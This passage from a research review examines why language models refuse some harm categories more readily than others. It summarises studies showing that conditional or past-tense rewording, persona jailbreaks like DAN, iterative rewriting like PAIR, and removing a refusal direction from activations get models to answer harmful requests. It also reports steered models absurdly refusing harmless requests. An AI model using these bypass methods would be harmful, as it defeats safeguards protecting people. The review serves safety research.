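A model may also learn to refuse requests that look like the ones in its safety training. In 2025 Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion found that changing a harmful request from the present to the past tense could be enough to get an answer. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, showed that tense is only one case of a wider problem. They took 100 harmful requests worded as commands and had a language model rewrite each in seven other forms, including statements, questions and conditional sentences. (A harmless command such as "Give me a bread recipe" could become a question about how people used to bake bread.)

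In a test of 16 models, a request counted as a success if any of ten answers was harmful. Requests phrased as conditional sentences worked best on every model, with success rates 15 to 71 percentage points higher than for commands. Allowing ten attempts accounts for part of that increase. On Gemma 2 2B, the increase was 60 points with ten attempts but 24 points with a single answer and no randomness.

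The models' internal signs of harm were about equally clear in every form, so the models hadn't simply failed to detect the harm. Klerings and colleagues then looked for a cause inside Gemma 2 2B and found a feature that responds to commands. When they strengthened it, the model refused every harmful non-command request it had previously answered. Strengthening random features had the same effect only 18% of the time. When they weakened the command feature, the model gave harmful answers to only 8% of harmful commands. Refusal in this model therefore seems to depend on both the harm in a request and its form.

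The bias probably comes from training data. In the data used to train the open model Olmo 3 to follow instructions, more than 80% of user prompts end in a command. Klerings and colleagues trained three versions of Llama 3.1 8B with different safety examples and measured success within ten attempts:

| Form of the harmful request | No safety examples | Safety examples all commands | Safety examples in mixed forms |
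| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Statement | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |
| Present-tense question | 69% | 38% | 10% |
| Past-tense question | 86% | 58% | 10% |

Mixed examples closed most of the gap but made the model worse at refusing commands, perhaps because its safety training included fewer commands. Commands were also less successful than conditionals in the version without safety examples, so those examples can't be the only cause of the difference.

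This is good causal evidence that wording affects refusal, but it isn't broken down by harm category. Wording can explain why categories differ only if persuasion changes the wording more in some categories than in others. Turning commands into questions probably isn't enough, since that lowered compliance on six of the eight models Xie and colleagues tested. Their result may differ partly because they made only one attempt per request.

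The choice of words seems a more promising explanation. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that less explicit wording with the same intent raised compliance in each harm category. If every category responds to softer wording, some could give way more because a rewriter can soften their wording further without changing the request.

### What happens inside the model

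As a model reads a prompt, it turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. Gemma 2 9B, for example, uses 3,584 numbers for each word or piece of a word at each layer. If there were only two numbers, researchers could plot every request as a dot on a sheet of paper. Suppose the harmless requests formed a cloud on the left and the harmful ones a cloud on the right. An arrow from the middle of the first cloud to the middle of the second would be a "direction" for harmfulness:

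direction = average of harmful requests − average of harmless requests

The same subtraction works with thousands of numbers. Researchers can measure how far a new request's activations lie along the arrow, add the arrow to move them further in that direction, or remove the part of them that lies along it. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that removing one such direction made chat models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

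Zhao, Huang and colleagues showed in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) that a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it. At the last word of the user's message, the model's internal representations of harmful requests were close together whether or not it went on to answer them. A few tokens later, after the markers that end the user's turn, the representations were grouped by whether the model would refuse. The directions that represent harmfulness and refusal are almost unrelated. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity was about 0.1, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle.

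To check this, the researchers asked the model whether a harmless request could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly", while the refusal direction generally left it at "No". A reader of their LessWrong forum post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may be fairly shallow and mostly produce the words of a refusal.

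Jailbreaks generally lowered the refusal reading, but the harmfulness reading stayed high for some of them. Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness reading to detect harmful prompts that the model had failed to refuse. On Qwen2 it detected 75% of the persuasive ones, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety filter. So in about three quarters of these cases, the model answered even though its harmfulness reading indicated harm. In the rest, the reading was too low to identify the request as harmful, and Karne also notes that persuasive rewording can lower it.

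Other jailbreaks affect the refusal and harmfulness readings differently. *HARC* (2026) reports that DAN, a well-known persona prompt, lowered the refusal reading but not the harmfulness reading. PAIR, in which a language model keeps rewriting the request, lowered the harmfulness reading while the refusal reading rose. PAIR is probably more similar to persuasive reframing than DAN is, because it rewrites the request itself.

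Whether persuasion lowers a model's harmfulness signal or only its refusal signal could matter a great deal for how harm categories differ. Zhao and colleagues say in their post that harmfulness directions may vary across categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. If persuasion only weakened a shared refusal signal, it should work about equally well on any two requests the model was equally inclined to refuse. If it also makes requests seem less harmful to the model, its effect could depend on the category. The comparison on Qwen2 can't settle this because it groups prompts by type of jailbreak rather than by harm category.

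#### Whether each category has its own refusal mechanism

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including hate speech, crime, inappropriate topics and advice. Most pairs of directions had a similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6, but adding any of them raised refusals in much the same way, for both harmful and harmless requests. Removing a single safety direction nearly eliminated refusals in those four groups, though models still refused 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. This suggests that refusals of hate speech and legal advice share most of their final step. The differences between them more likely arise earlier, when the model assesses the request.

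Some categories may have additional protection. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) identified internal features involved in refusal, some of them common to every harm category and others shared by only a few. Intervening on these features to override refusals worked least well for adult content and child abuse.

By the end of a prompt, models' activations contain information about the request's harm category. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) describes a simple classifier that uses these activations. Given one request from a category and one from outside it, the classifier ranked the request from the category higher 89% of the time for harassment and 97% for hate. It did almost as well on average at the first layer, so much of this information may come directly from the words in the request. These results don't show whether models use the information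 when deciding to comply or refuse.

### How models refuse in different categories

The separate directions seem to affect mainly the style of a refusal. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions about the model's own instructions. When they added the direction for harmful content to questions about instructions, Gemma 2 9B still refused but warned about harm instead of describing itself. Strengthening related features on ordinary questions sometimes produced absurd refusals, including one that called learning Spanish "potentially dangerous". Most of their tests used only 10 to 20 requests of each kind, and they didn't compare harm categories such as fraud and violence.

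In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests in 14 categories to 16 models. The models failed to deliver what the user wanted for 95% of requests about violent crimes but only 47% of requests for specialised advice. About 70% of refusals included a moral or legal objection, 23% included no reason, and only 6% cited the model's own rules.

Models expressed the most sympathy when refusing requests about suicide and self-harm, although about 40% of these refusals still criticised the request. They refused most bluntly on sexual and violent harm, where they were also least likely to offer a safer alternative. Across all categories, 39% of refusals included a safer alternative.

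These styles of refusal might affect persuasion, because a reason for refusing gives the user something to answer. If a model declines to draft a contract because it isn't a lawyer, the user can promise that a lawyer will check the result. It is harder to answer an objection that the act itself is wrong. This would fit Jordan's suggestion that models tend to stay consistent with the reason they gave. But Li and colleagues didn't try to overturn the models' refusals, so their results don't show whether some kinds are easier to overturn than others.

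The alternatives that models offer when they refuse also make compliance harder to score. The judge model and the human raters agreed only 83% of the time on whether a refusal contained a useful alternative. A judge that mistakes an alternative for compliance would make more errors in categories where models offer more alternatives.

### What developers choose to allow

Some differences between categories are deliberate. GPT-4o is willing to give advice on adult topics but not to write sexually explicit text. Xie and colleagues point out that this matches the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The May 2024 version permitted discussion of adult topics but not erotica. Most earlier versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also refused most of the requests for advice.

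Compliance also changed between versions of other developers' models. In SORRY-Bench, overall compliance rose from 12% to 35% between the 70B versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and fell from 33% to 7% between Gemini Pro and Gemini 1.5. These changes are weaker evidence than the close match on adult topics, because new versions differ in many ways besides policy. The figures are also for plain requests, not persuasive ones. A policy can explain why a category has a high baseline, which leaves little room for persuasion to increase compliance, but it can't be used to tell how well the model will resist a persuasive appeal on a forbidden subject.

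Extra filters can hide the effect of persuasion in the categories that developers consider most dangerous. Suppose persuasion raises a model's compliance with requests about biological weapons from 10% to 60%, but a filter blocks 90% of these requests regardless of wording. Users would see compliance rise from 1% to 6%, or 5 percentage points instead of 50. The same model could look far easier to persuade about fraud only because no filter covers that subject. OpenAI's additional checks on biological and cybersecurity requests could have this effect.

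OpenAI has also changed how it trains models to handle dual-use requests. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that earlier training taught models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent, which is a weakness if users can disguise their intent. OpenAI instead trained GPT-5 to limit what its answers contain, so that it can explain a biological or cybersecurity topic in general terms but withhold details that would enable harm. Yuan and colleagues report that this made the model safer, especially on dual-use requests, and its remaining failures less severe.

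If this training works as intended, a persuasive story should gain the user less, because the limit on the model's answer depends less on whether the story is convincing. The training also makes yes/no scoring less informative, because a general answer may get the same score even if persuasion adds dangerous detail.

Uppaal and colleagues found that even high-level answers to ambiguous requests were often unsafe, because they could still reveal useful mechanisms or weak points. Answers were much safer when the model first turned the request into a safer task and then helped with that. Across the 20 models, tasks that asked for an explanation or troubleshooting had more safety failures than tasks that asked for a plan or procedure. This is compatible with Jordan's finding that models answer requests for explanations far more readily than operational requests, since models may give more harmful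 explanations because they are more willing to explain.

### Human text and human feedback

Meincke and colleagues have a more general explanation for why persuasion works. Models learn from human writing and then from human feedback, so they may pick up human responses to authority, flattery or commitment. Zeng and colleagues make a similar suggestion, and note that the word "persuasion" appears more than 1.5 million times in C4, a large collection of web text used for training. This count is weak evidence, since a text can discuss persuasion without being persuasive, and most persuasive writing never uses the word.

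Feedback from people might matter as well. Zeng and colleagues wondered whether Claude's early resistance came from its training on AI feedback. But Claude Haiku 4.5 later gave way to several appeals in the experiments with matched controls, so such training doesn't seem to be enough to protect a model.

This explanation doesn't predict which categories should give way. Someone could extend it by supposing that human writing contains more scenes of a pharmacist accepting a doctor's word than of someone writing a racist speech because a stranger has credentials. Testing that would require counting such scenes in training data, or training models on text with different proportions of them.

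### Where the explanations predict different results

Most of these explanations predict that models will resist requests for hate speech, because the rules against it are relatively clear, it has few legitimate uses and its wording is openly harmful. Results for hate speech therefore can't distinguish between them. Hazardous chemistry is a better test because the explanations predict different results. Clear rules should make models resist these requests, whereas the subject's legitimate uses and neutral technical vocabulary should make them more likely to comply. A filter could also block the requests in the finished product even if the model would comply.

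| Explanation | What should shrink the gaps between categories | Causal evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear definition | Equally precise training rules for every category | None |
| Legitimate use | Requests with equally plausible uses | Mixed results from changing the user's role, purpose or reasons |
| Surface wording | The same sentence form and explicitness | Strong for sentence form, but without results by category |
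| Internal representation | Equal harmfulness readings before and after persuasion | Steering changes refusals; the link to persuasion by category is untested |
| Developers' choices | The same policy and filters for every category | No controlled experiment; GPT-4o's answers on adult topics match a published policy |
| Human text and feedback | No specific prediction | None |

An experiment could test both legitimate use and wording by writing each request in four versions: explicit with no reason, explicit with a professional reason, softened with no reason, and softened with a professional reason. If adding the reason raised compliance more for medicines than for hate speech even when the wording stayed the same, legitimate use would be the better explanation. Wording would be the better explanation if the categories differed only after softening. Running the experiment on an open model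 without filters would also let researchers check whether the harmfulness reading fell more in the categories where compliance rose more.
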